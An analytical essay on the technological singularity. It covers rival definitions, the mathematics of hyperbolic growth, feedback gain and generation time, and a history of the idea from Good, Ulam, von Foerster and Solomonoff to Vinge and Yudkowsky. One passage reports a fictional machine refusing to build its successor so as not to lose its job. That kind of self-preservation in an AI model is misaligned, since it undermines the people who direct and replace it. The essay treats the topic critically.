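# The technological singularity as AI-accelerated AI development: definitions and the idea of recursive self-improvement

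## What a singularity is, and four things the word can name

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to follow or control. Writers on technology borrowed the word from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity is undefined. They have since used it to mean a long acceleration of technology, the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, a point beyond which nobody can forecast, and a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of later AI systems.

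In 2026 several technology company leaders announced that the singularity had begun, but they did not all mean the same thing. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered it on 1 January. They were looking at commercial signs. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that incorporations through one Stripe product had more than doubled and that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, also dated the start to 2026, but *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) uses the word for scientific and technical progress so fast that people struggle to keep up with it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now in the singularity". In the same conversation, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already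 in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described an exponential curve with no single tipping point.

Some meanings of the word "singularity" are incompatible. People who use it to mean smooth exponential growth can extend the curve to estimate roughly what machines will do in 2035, but that estimate is worthless if the singularity is the point where forecasting fails. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, observed that the modest versions of the idea support one another, while the strong versions tend to contradict one another. The Collisons conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knows, none of these executives has defined it at all.

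### Growth that has an end date

The mathematical sense is the exact one. Let x be some quantity that contributes to its own growth, such as the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that it grows according to

dx/dt = k·x^p

The left-hand side is how fast x is growing at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly the speed depends on the current size of x.

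When p = 0, x grows at the same speed whatever its size, so it rises in a straight line. When p = 1, its speed is proportional to its size, so it grows exponentially. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, x keeps doubling about every seven years. Exponential growth has no singularity because x, though it eventually becomes very large, is still finite on any given date.

If p = 2, doubling x makes it grow four times as fast. With the same start and the same k, x is 2 after 5 years, 10 after 9 years, 100 after 9.9 years, and infinite at year 10, when the exponential with the same k has reached only 2.7. This happens because the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, and the next 1.25, so the lengths of infinitely many doublings add up to 10 years. A quantity that would reach infinity at a definite date has a finite-time singularity, and growth whose rate rises with size strongly enough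 to produce one is called hyperbolic growth.

Any p above 1 produces a singularity, but a smaller p delays it. It comes in year 20 if p = 1.5 and in year 100 if p = 1.1.

A quantity can grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity on a fixed date. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the two seem inseparable only when the equation is written with a power of x. He uses a more general test, which divides the range from the starting value to infinity into short stretches and adds up the time x needs to cross each one. The time for each stretch is its length divided by the speed there. There is an end date exactly when the total time is finite. Growth at a speed proportional to x·log(x) outruns every exponential, but its total time is infinite, so it has no end date. With k at 0.1 again and a start at 2.7, such a quantity passes 15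 after ten years, 1,600 after twenty and 500 million after thirty.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Something the model leaves out must take over before the end date. Whether an infinite x is paradoxical also depends on what x measures. If x is the average time an AI system runs between mistakes, it goes to infinity when the system stops making mistakes, while the success rate only reaches 100%. Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale too. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the usual rating for chess players, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Taking logarithms cannot create or remove an end date, however, because a quantity grows without bound exactly when its logarithm does.

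### The loop and its gain

The growth equation doesn't specify how x drives its own growth. For AI, the proposed mechanism is that an improved system helps people build the next one, or later builds it in their place. I. J. Good argued for this in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines.

The behavior of such a loop depends first on its gain, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next round. If the gain is 0.5 and researchers make one unit of improvement, the improved system adds half a unit in the next round, then a quarter, and so on, until the process dies out with a total of 2 units. With a gain of 0.9, the process also dies out, but the researchers' 1 unit becomes 10, so a loop can greatly multiply their work without sustaining itself. Above a gain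 of 1, every round adds more than the last, and the process continues without further outside work. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction going critical, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

A gain above 1 is not enough for a singularity. If the gain is 1.1 and every round takes a year, the yearly addition grows by 10% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The length of a round, from one improved system to the next one it helps to build, also matters. Ord calls this the generation time and argues that modellers have neglected it. If the generation time has a positive minimum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so x stays finite however steeply the gain climbs.

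If the rule in the p = 2 example is applied once a year instead of continuously, each year adds 0.1·x², where x is the value at the start of that year. At year 10, when the continuous version becomes infinite, x is 6.1. It reaches about 16,000 at year 15 and about 26 million a year later. The continuous version reaches infinity because it assumes the loop has no delay. With a delay, x still grows very fast, but there is no singularity.

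For x to become infinite by some date, the rounds have to shorten fast enough. If they take six months, then three, then six weeks, halving each time, infinitely many fit into one year, and x becomes infinite even if each round adds only one unit. If they take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter, they also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty, but the number completed by any date is finite. Ord states the requirement as a theorem with two conditions, both of which must hold. The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, and the improvements must add up to infinity.

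Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes several feedback loops in AI development by how long each round takes. Improving software has the shortest delay because it only requires training new models, and expanding chip production has the longest because it requires building new factories. Ord thinks it very unlikely that these delays can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops run in seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software tools around itself, but they change so little of what makes a system good at research that he expects their gains to run out quickly. If he is right, a strong loop would normally produce faster-than-exponential growth without becoming infinite at a finite date.

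### Three claims about the loop

Talk of an AI singularity therefore tends to bundle together three claims that need separate evidence:

- The loop exists. AI systems contribute to the development of later AI systems.
- The loop sustains itself. Its gain is above 1, so that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. The name for this is self-sustaining acceleration.
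- The loop is singular. Its rounds shorten so fast that, on the model, capability would reach infinity at a definite date.

Evidence that the loop exists is easy to find. Ord lists AI systems that have found better methods for training neural networks, discovered a faster way to multiply matrices, and written code for their successors. These examples don't establish how large the gain is, because a real contribution can still return less than it took to produce.

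The gain can in principle be measured, but measurements can't establish that growth is singular unless the form of the equation is already known. Whether growth is singular depends on how it behaves at every higher level of capability, and measurements cover only a limited range. For example, if a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and continued in this pattern, it would never reach infinity, as Ord points out. An observer with the power-law equation in mind would nevertheless conclude from those three months that the growth was hyperbolic.

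A loop can matter without being singular or even self-sustaining. If AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord thinks this alone could be dangerous.

### Recursive self-improvement, broad and strict

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that also has more than one meaning. In the broad sense, AI systems speed up the development of later AI systems while people still take part. In the strict sense, an AI system designs and builds its more capable successor without human help, and the successor can do the same. Ord uses the term very broadly, for everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon stop. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, uses the strict sense and gives a good reason for preferring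 it, which is that one can in principle check whether a system meets it. Altman's claim in a June 2025 essay fell well short of the strict sense. He described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and added that this was different from a system updating its own code autonomously.

The strict sense depends on who does the work, not on the gain. An AI system could build its successor unaided, and that successor could build another, with each step smaller than the last until progress stopped. People could also remain in the loop while its gain was above 1, at least until their speed became the bottleneck.

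Both senses also leave open the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in almost every field. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, a sudden takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement could be gradual, or at least begin that way.

### Cause, rate, level and limit

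Definitions of "singularity" become easier to compare once one asks what sort of thing each of them names.

- A cause: the singularity is the feedback loop itself, machines improving machines.
- A rate: it is a period in which progress follows a certain shape of growth, or simply outpaces people.
- A level: it is the arrival of machines that surpass human beings.
- A limit on prediction: it is the point beyond which people can no longer foresee what happens.

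Many definitions mix these meanings, including those of Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularize the term. The reference page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, gives meanings ranging from a period of rapid change (a rate) to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence (a level). Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* opens by defining it as a limit, a threshold past which humans cannot predict the technology's advancement.

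Sorted this way, much of the 2026 dispute looks less like a disagreement about machines and more like one about definitions. When Clark says that the singularity has begun, he is talking about the rate of progress. He quotes Vinge on a point where "our models must be discarded", but then tells his audience what to expect over the coming years, which would make little sense if he took that limit on prediction literally. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Shivam quotes, rejects definition by rate: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Marcus tries several definitions, including a future people can no longer foresee and a machine far beyond any human, and concludes that none has been met. He could be right about all of them, and Clark could still be right about the pace of science.

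Reaching one of the four does not guarantee the others. People might use ordinary research to build machines that surpass them, with little or no feedback loop. A loop might also speed up research for years and then stall below the human level.

The four also differ in how an observer could detect them. An observer can look for a cause inside the laboratories, and can roughly measure a rate or a level. A limit on prediction is harder to detect. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* relays the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison to someone falling into a black hole, who crosses the event horizon, the point of no return, while everything still seems the same.

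## Machines that design better machines, 1932–1985

The idea of machines that design better machines and the word "singularity" have separate histories. A science fiction writer and several computing pioneers developed the idea, and I. J. Good called the result an explosion. The word entered the discussion of technology through a remark about human life in general by John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. A study of world population popularized the idea of growth that becomes infinite on a specific date. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff combined this kind of growth with machines that design better machines in one pair of equations, without using the word "singularity".

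### Fiction, Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution", published in *Amazing Stories* in 1932, is set in the 26th century, when thinking machines do humanity's work. The human race does not survive a war with invaders from outside the solar system, but the machines design a successor unlike themselves, a being of pure force, which defeats the invaders. This resembles recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, since people have no part in the later stages. But the story is about one kind of being replacing another, and Campbell does not argue that each successor should arrive sooner than the one before.

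Alan Turing said more about speed, writing in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas about machine intelligence). In the passage Muehlhauser describes, computers improve by learning, and Turing's argument doesn't yet depend on machines building their own successors.

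Four years later John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to bring ten people together for two months in the summer of 1956. Their *Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave the field its name, lists seven topics, the fifth of which is self-improvement. In three sentences, they wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some existing schemes for this deserved study, and that one could probably also study the question abstractly. They treated self-improvement as one ability to work on among others, such as language and abstraction, and did not discuss where it might lead.

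### Good's lecture at IBM

Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In December 1958 he lectured at an IBM laboratory on the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network, and IBM issued the text the next year. Most of Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, is about neurons, but one paragraph near the end proposes that once someone has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can use it to design a better one. Good thought that an "explosion" would clearly follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether the outcome was utopia or extermination would depend on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

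Earlier in the lecture he had described another way for a machine to improve. He defined a learning system as one that uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching some aim. Its method of changing that procedure is itself a procedure, so the system can learn to improve that too, and so on. This kind of self-improvement happens within a single machine, whereas the explosion comes from one machine designing another.

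Good also argued that the change would be sudden. He guessed that a mechanical brain would not be really useful until it was near some critical size, so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He therefore valued research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he expected to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

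Good forecast that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1988. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he guessed 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

### The argument of 1965

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he based on talks given in 1962 and 1963. He calls a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Laid out in steps, his argument runs like this:

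1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at designing machines, and can design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and so can its successors. There is "unquestionably" an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded from this that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

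Good didn't spell out why an ultraintelligent machine should be able to design something better than itself, but there is a decent argument for it. People would have designed the first such machine. If it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, which includes the machine itself.

Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but no one person would have designed it. He expected that many people would have to "talk big" and others build small before anyone could draw up the plans. A machine might therefore outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of the thousands who had produced it. This probably doesn't defeat Good's argument, since people could build more copies of the machine or give it more time. But matching the whole group is an extra step, and Solomonoff later made it a separate milestone.

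The larger gap in Good's argument is the step from a better machine to an intelligence explosion. That step requires each improvement to make the next one at least as easy to find, a premise Good never stated. Otherwise, machines may keep getting better while the difficulty of improving them grows faster than their abilities.

Suppose, for example, that a machine with twice the design ability does design work twice as fast, and that the first doubling of ability takes a year.

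- If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the second needs six months, the third three months, and ability becomes infinite after two years.
- If every doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, each needs a year. Growth is exponential.
- If every doubling takes four times as much work, they need one year, then two, then four, then eight. Ability rises in a straight line.

In all three cases, every machine designs a better one, as Good's stated premises require. When each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the unstated premise only just holds, because the designer's improvement offsets the added difficulty. When each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, the premise fails, and the result would hardly count as an explosion.

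In a note to the 1962 article, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever happened in any science. He was describing a rate and wasn't claiming that intelligence would become infinite, so exponential growth could count as explosive if the doublings were short enough.

Good's supporting argument was about cost. In 1962 he imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For a small percentage more, he thought, they could build a baby Newton or better. They could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He made a similar argument in 1965, after B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied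 that if people could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the price.

If this is right, the step from human level to somewhat above it is easy. The later steps, which the explosion depends on, may still be hard.

Good comes closest to stating the missing premise in his 1962 article. He accepted that machines might reach a "ceiling" and remain merely very useful for translation and information retrieval, in which case the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred men and women. He thought there was probably no such ceiling. He also mentioned that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organize, like a business that has grown too large, but he preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer.

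His opponents do not need to show that there is a ceiling, however. Progress can slow to a crawl without one, as it does in relative terms in the straight-line case. An editor's note printed after the article came closer to this concern, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the same doubt applies to designing better minds. The doubt reappears in later criticism of Good and in modern growth models.

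Good gave more attention to the possibility that a machine might not cooperate, recalling a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. His solution was to let the machine improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognizable. He seems to have thought that a machine could set off the same intelligence explosion either by building a successor or by enlarging itself.

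### How Good thought people would build it

Good described the intelligence explosion in a few lines of a long paper. He spent most of the rest on the brain, memory and meaning, because he thought understanding them would help people design the first ultraintelligent machine. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

Good expected that computers would soon send pulses perhaps a million times as fast as the brain, but the human cortex has about five billion neurons, and a great many of them work at once. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating together, and that the likely way to build it was as a very large artificial neural network. He suggested connecting the units by radio. Each artificial neuron would contain a tiny short-range transmitter and receiver. Neurons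 tuned to nearly the same frequency would be connected, and closer tuning would strengthen the connection. An ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system would handle the tasks better suited to them.

The network would learn as a child does, through reward and punishment. Each artificial synapse would have a fixed set of possible strengths. Its strength would have a small chance of rising one step after a successful use, and a small chance of falling one step after a long period of disuse. Good wanted these chances small because the machine would be useless if the strengths changed too quickly.

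The machine would also need ordinary language, both to learn quickly from its instructor and, later, to teach the instructor. Good thought programmers could avoid solving every problem of meaning in advance, because a network with the right settings might learn meaning from experience. He adapted his theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who held that a thought corresponds to a large group of neurons firing together, called a cell assembly. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that stay active for a while after the main group stops firing and help call up related thoughts. He conceded that the theory was speculative.

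Simulating every neuron in the brain at ten dollars apiece would cost about a hundred billion dollars. To judge whether that was worth paying, Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and guessed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", though he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million without seeing the machine first.

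Until the machine existed, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in very close partnership, and he thought their achievements by about 1980 would encourage large grants for further development. This is a milder loop, in which AI speeds up AI development by attracting funds and people take part throughout.

### Von Neumann's singularity

The word "singularity", unlike Good's "explosion", came into the subject through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 memorial article for von Neumann, who had died the year before, Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. He wrote that history seemed to be nearing an "essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, von Neumann is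 the first person known to have discussed a singularity in technological progress.

Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge noted that von Neumann used the word "singularity" but still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity.

The omission is a little surprising, because von Neumann had worked out how an automaton could construct a copy of itself, and had argued that above a certain level of complexity an automaton could construct others more complex than itself. He had the beginnings of the idea of recursive self-improvement, but in the conversation as Ulam reports it, he doesn't connect that idea to the word "singularity".

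The phrase "essential singularity" also has an exact mathematical meaning, which both men knew well. A function such as 1/z has a simpler kind of singularity at zero, called a pole, where its size grows without limit. Near an essential singularity, a function of a complex variable comes arbitrarily close to every complex number, however small the neighbourhood around the point, so it has no limit there, finite or infinite. One remembered sentence is too little to tell whether von Neumann, or Ulam, meant the phrase so exactly, though it would be a good image for a future about which nobody can say anything.

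### Infinity on a Friday

The best-known early date for an infinity came from demography. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had collected estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years and fitted a curve to them:

N = 1.79×10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero, so N goes to infinity. That date falls in mid-November, and von Foerster and his coauthors chose the 13th, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. They put the uncertainty at about five and a half years either way.

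The curve belongs to the same family as the growth equation dx/dt = k·x^p. Differentiating it shows that the population N grows at a rate proportional to N^2.01, almost exactly the case p = 2, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. In the paper's explanation, animals in a crowded space compete, so their growth slows as their numbers rise, but people communicate and form coalitions. A larger human population can therefore act more and more like a single player in a game against nature, which makes growth per person faster.

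Set against United Nations estimates, the formula gives these populations, in billions:

| Year | Formula | Actual, about |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years after publication, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1990 the prediction was still slightly too low. The real population fell below the curve only in the mid-1990s, and the gap then widened very quickly.

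The population growth rate fell below the formula's prediction in the mid-1970s, some twenty years before the total did. The formula implied growth of 1.9% a year in 1975, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.3% in 2000 and 1% in 2020.

Growth slowed because people began to have fewer children. The world average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1960s to under two and a half by the early 2020s. For most of history, more people had meant more inventions and more food, and more food had meant more surviving children. In the twentieth century, as child deaths fell, contraception spread, and women gained schooling, richer societies came to have smaller families. People kept inventing things, but the gains no longer fed back into population growth.

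Even without that change, the curve could not have held to the end. In its final year, the population would have had to double in about five months, less than the length of a pregnancy. This illustrates Toby Ord's point about generation time with a case where the minimum is well known.

The world has about 8.3 billion people in November 2026, a number that the formula reached in 2004. The formula's failure was already clear by 2000. The curve had fitted two thousand years of estimates, had a plausible mechanism behind it and then stayed roughly right for another three decades, but none of this was good evidence about 2026. The end date of a fitted hyperbola holds only if the mechanism keeps working in conditions that nobody has yet observed. Checking this requires data on the mechanism itself (here, births), because the total can still seem to fit the curve for decades after the mechanism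 has failed.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the theory of prediction, took part in the Dartmouth meeting and circulated a manuscript there called "An Inductive Inference Machine", according to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. Nearly thirty years later, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) tried to estimate when machines would overtake the scientific community.

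He listed a series of milestones, beginning with the Dartmouth meeting. The second was a general theory of problem solving, which he placed 1 to 50 years away, most likely 2 to 25. Within another five or ten years there would be machines that could usefully work on improving themselves and machines that could read almost any English text. A machine about as good as one person at mathematics, science and industrial problems would follow a few years later. Perhaps ten years after that, people could have ten thousand copies, together roughly equal to the whole community of computer scientists. The final milestone was a machine with many times that community's capacity.

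He acknowledged that attempts at self-improvement had so far produced poor results. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields but had not found good rules of thumb for improving itself.

In Solomonoff's equations, though, the infinity comes from machines becoming cheaper, not cleverer. The same money buys more of them, and they do more research on making computers cheaper still.

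Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let x be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, at the moment when the machines become comparable to the human community. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The model has two equations:

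dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Under the first, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. Under the second, doubling the community doubles the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper. Solomonoff set A at 0.173 so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years, as engineers were doing at the time.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves a relation between c and x, namely x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R. Putting this back into the first equation gives

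dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The c² term makes this another version of the p = 2 case, so c becomes infinite at a definite date for any positive spending R. Solomonoff gives the wait as 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending by a factor of a hundred delays that date by only about 17 years. Integrating his equation gives slightly shorter waits of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, but the delay is still about 17 years.

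To estimate dates, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million in forty years, and the process could start around 2025, provided that the software existed by then. Spending $10 million a year would make R equal to 0.1, and the "infinity point" would come some 11 years later, in about 2036. In an afterthought he added that his price for the brain-equivalent hardware might be too low by a factor of three to ten. But he thought he might have overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far more fully than scientists can by talking.

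Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, noting that such results in science usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point. He claimed only that the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. Even that claim requires the equations to hold until shortly before the infinity point. With R at 0.1, the community is 1.9 times its original size after five years, 3.8 times after eight and about 12 times after ten. It reaches 100 times only about six weeks before the infinity point. By then computing would have to be some 8,700 times cheaper than at the start, and its cost would be halving every two weeks. The equations also contain no delays, unlike real chip production, so a new machine starts work the moment someone pays for it, and its discoveries lower prices at once. If the model breaks down even a year before its infinity, it no longer supports the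 prediction of hundredfold growth.

The critical assumption, he wrote, was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He foresaw several more, enough to cut the cost by a few further factors of ten. For any reductions after that, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

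Changing this assumption shows how much the result depends on it. If computing stops getting cheaper once the machines arrive, spending at the same rate only doubles the community in 11 years. If the cost keeps halving every four years but the machines' research doesn't speed this up, the community grows exponentially, to about four times its size in the same period. Growth becomes infinite only if more research brings faster percentage improvement, and keeps doing so at every level of technology.

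That last condition is a numerical version of the premise missing from Good's argument. Solomonoff assumed a generous version, in which every halving of cost takes the same amount of research. If each halving instead takes one and a half times as much research as the one before, c still becomes infinite at a definite date, but later. If each takes twice as much, growth is only exponential, and if each takes more than twice as much, growth is slower than exponential. So the result depends on how quickly research gets harder. Solomonoff had no measurement of this, and modern growth models try to estimate it.

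He was more worried about what people would do with the results. A scientific community a hundred times as large might produce a century's discoveries in a year, and he asked his readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving within twelve months. But he didn't conclude that the future would become impossible to foresee. He expected the machines, with much better models and far more computing power, to predict the effects of social decisions better than anyone ever had, although some obstacles would remain, such as people changing their behaviour after hearing a forecast.

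## How the word came to have several meanings, 1983–2010

Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into the discussion of intelligent machines in 1983, though he didn't believe that anything would become infinite. Two years later, Solomonoff described an infinity without using the word. Later writers applied it to research cycles that keep getting shorter, to exponential growth in technology, and to a jump in the growth rate of the world economy. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), which he presented in 2010.

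### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a short column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity. He compared it to the centre of a black hole, because the world would pass beyond human understanding. He added that this was already a problem for novelists, who could set a story more than a century ahead only if something like a nuclear war in between kept the world intelligible.

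He developed the idea for a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he lists four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
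- Biologists improve the human brain.

Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested, for example, letting mixed teams of people and computers into chess tournaments. He also thought the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did.

He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window still open in late 2026. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but nobody knew how much computing power would be enough. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants thought that computers as powerful as the brain were ten to forty years away. A minority thought a single neuron might do far more computing than others assumed, in which case the machines of the day might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion.

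He argues for rapid change afterwards by comparing thought with evolution. Animals adapt through natural selection, which tests each change in the world itself. People can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater mind would run such tests faster still, and could use them to create even greater minds in even less time. This offers a reason why Good's intelligence explosion would speed up, but it applies only to problems that a mind can solve by thinking, because a machine would still have to wait for the results of any experiments it needed.

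Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind with a superior kind of intelligence. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever have a human insight. His claim that people can't foresee the future depends mostly on strong superhumanity, because a fast human mind would still think human thoughts, even if people found it hard to keep up with.

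Vinge therefore defined the singularity by the level of intelligence reached, which must be superhuman. In his account, the limit on prediction follows from the arrival of that intelligence, and a feedback loop makes the change sudden. He used one word for all three ideas, and it was not obvious which of them he could give up.

### Yudkowsky's four years

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, published an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He started from the premise that computing speed doubles about every two years, a loose form of Moore's law, which strictly concerns the number of transistors on a chip. In the opening, which Papworth (2005) reproduces in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, he observes that the doubling takes two years of *work*. If AIs do that work while running on the computers they design, it still takes them two subjective years, but those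 years take less calendar time with each new computer.

Once these AIs match human engineers, they need two years to double computing speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which time computing speed has doubled infinitely many times. This is a version of the p = 2 growth equation that Solomonoff had reached eleven years earlier. Yudkowsky's researchers get faster machines only after each full doubling. If they benefited from each small improvement at once, computing speed would become infinite after 2.9 years.

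The researchers in this scenario have the same ideas sooner, but nobody gets smarter. For this reason, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion in a 2010 analysis of the singularity. Yudkowsky identifies a cause, and his argument leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense.

The argument depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking and nothing else. Suppose each new generation of chips also spends three months in a factory, however fast its designers think. The doublings then take 27 months, 15, 9, 6, 4½, and so on, approaching three months but never reaching it. Speed still ends up growing about sixteenfold a year, but it never becomes infinite.

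Readers on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life, attacked other parts of the argument. Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was still doubling every two years. He thought chips were already near saturation and expected the next jump to come from massively parallel machines. Computing kept improving despite the plateau he described, but he had a point about parallelism. Since the mid-2000s, most of the gains have come from processors working in parallel. More processors let an AI laboratory run more automated researchers, but don't necessarily make each one faster, and Yudkowsky's series depends on that increase in speed.

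Sullivan (1998) objected to Yudkowsky's description of the engineers behind past progress as "constant, unenhanced minds". Programs already helped them lay out chips and simulate the designs, so each generation of computers was helping to design the next. I think this is the more damaging objection. If that loop had run for decades without shortening the doubling time, something must have been offsetting the gains, most likely the growing difficulty of designing chips.

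Hanson (1998), an economist then at Berkeley, nevertheless told the list that this was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Within hours Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback. He agreed that nothing justified assuming endless equal doublings, or AIs with exactly human abilities. He thought the real process would be faster, because the series left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. He believed that with hardware equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

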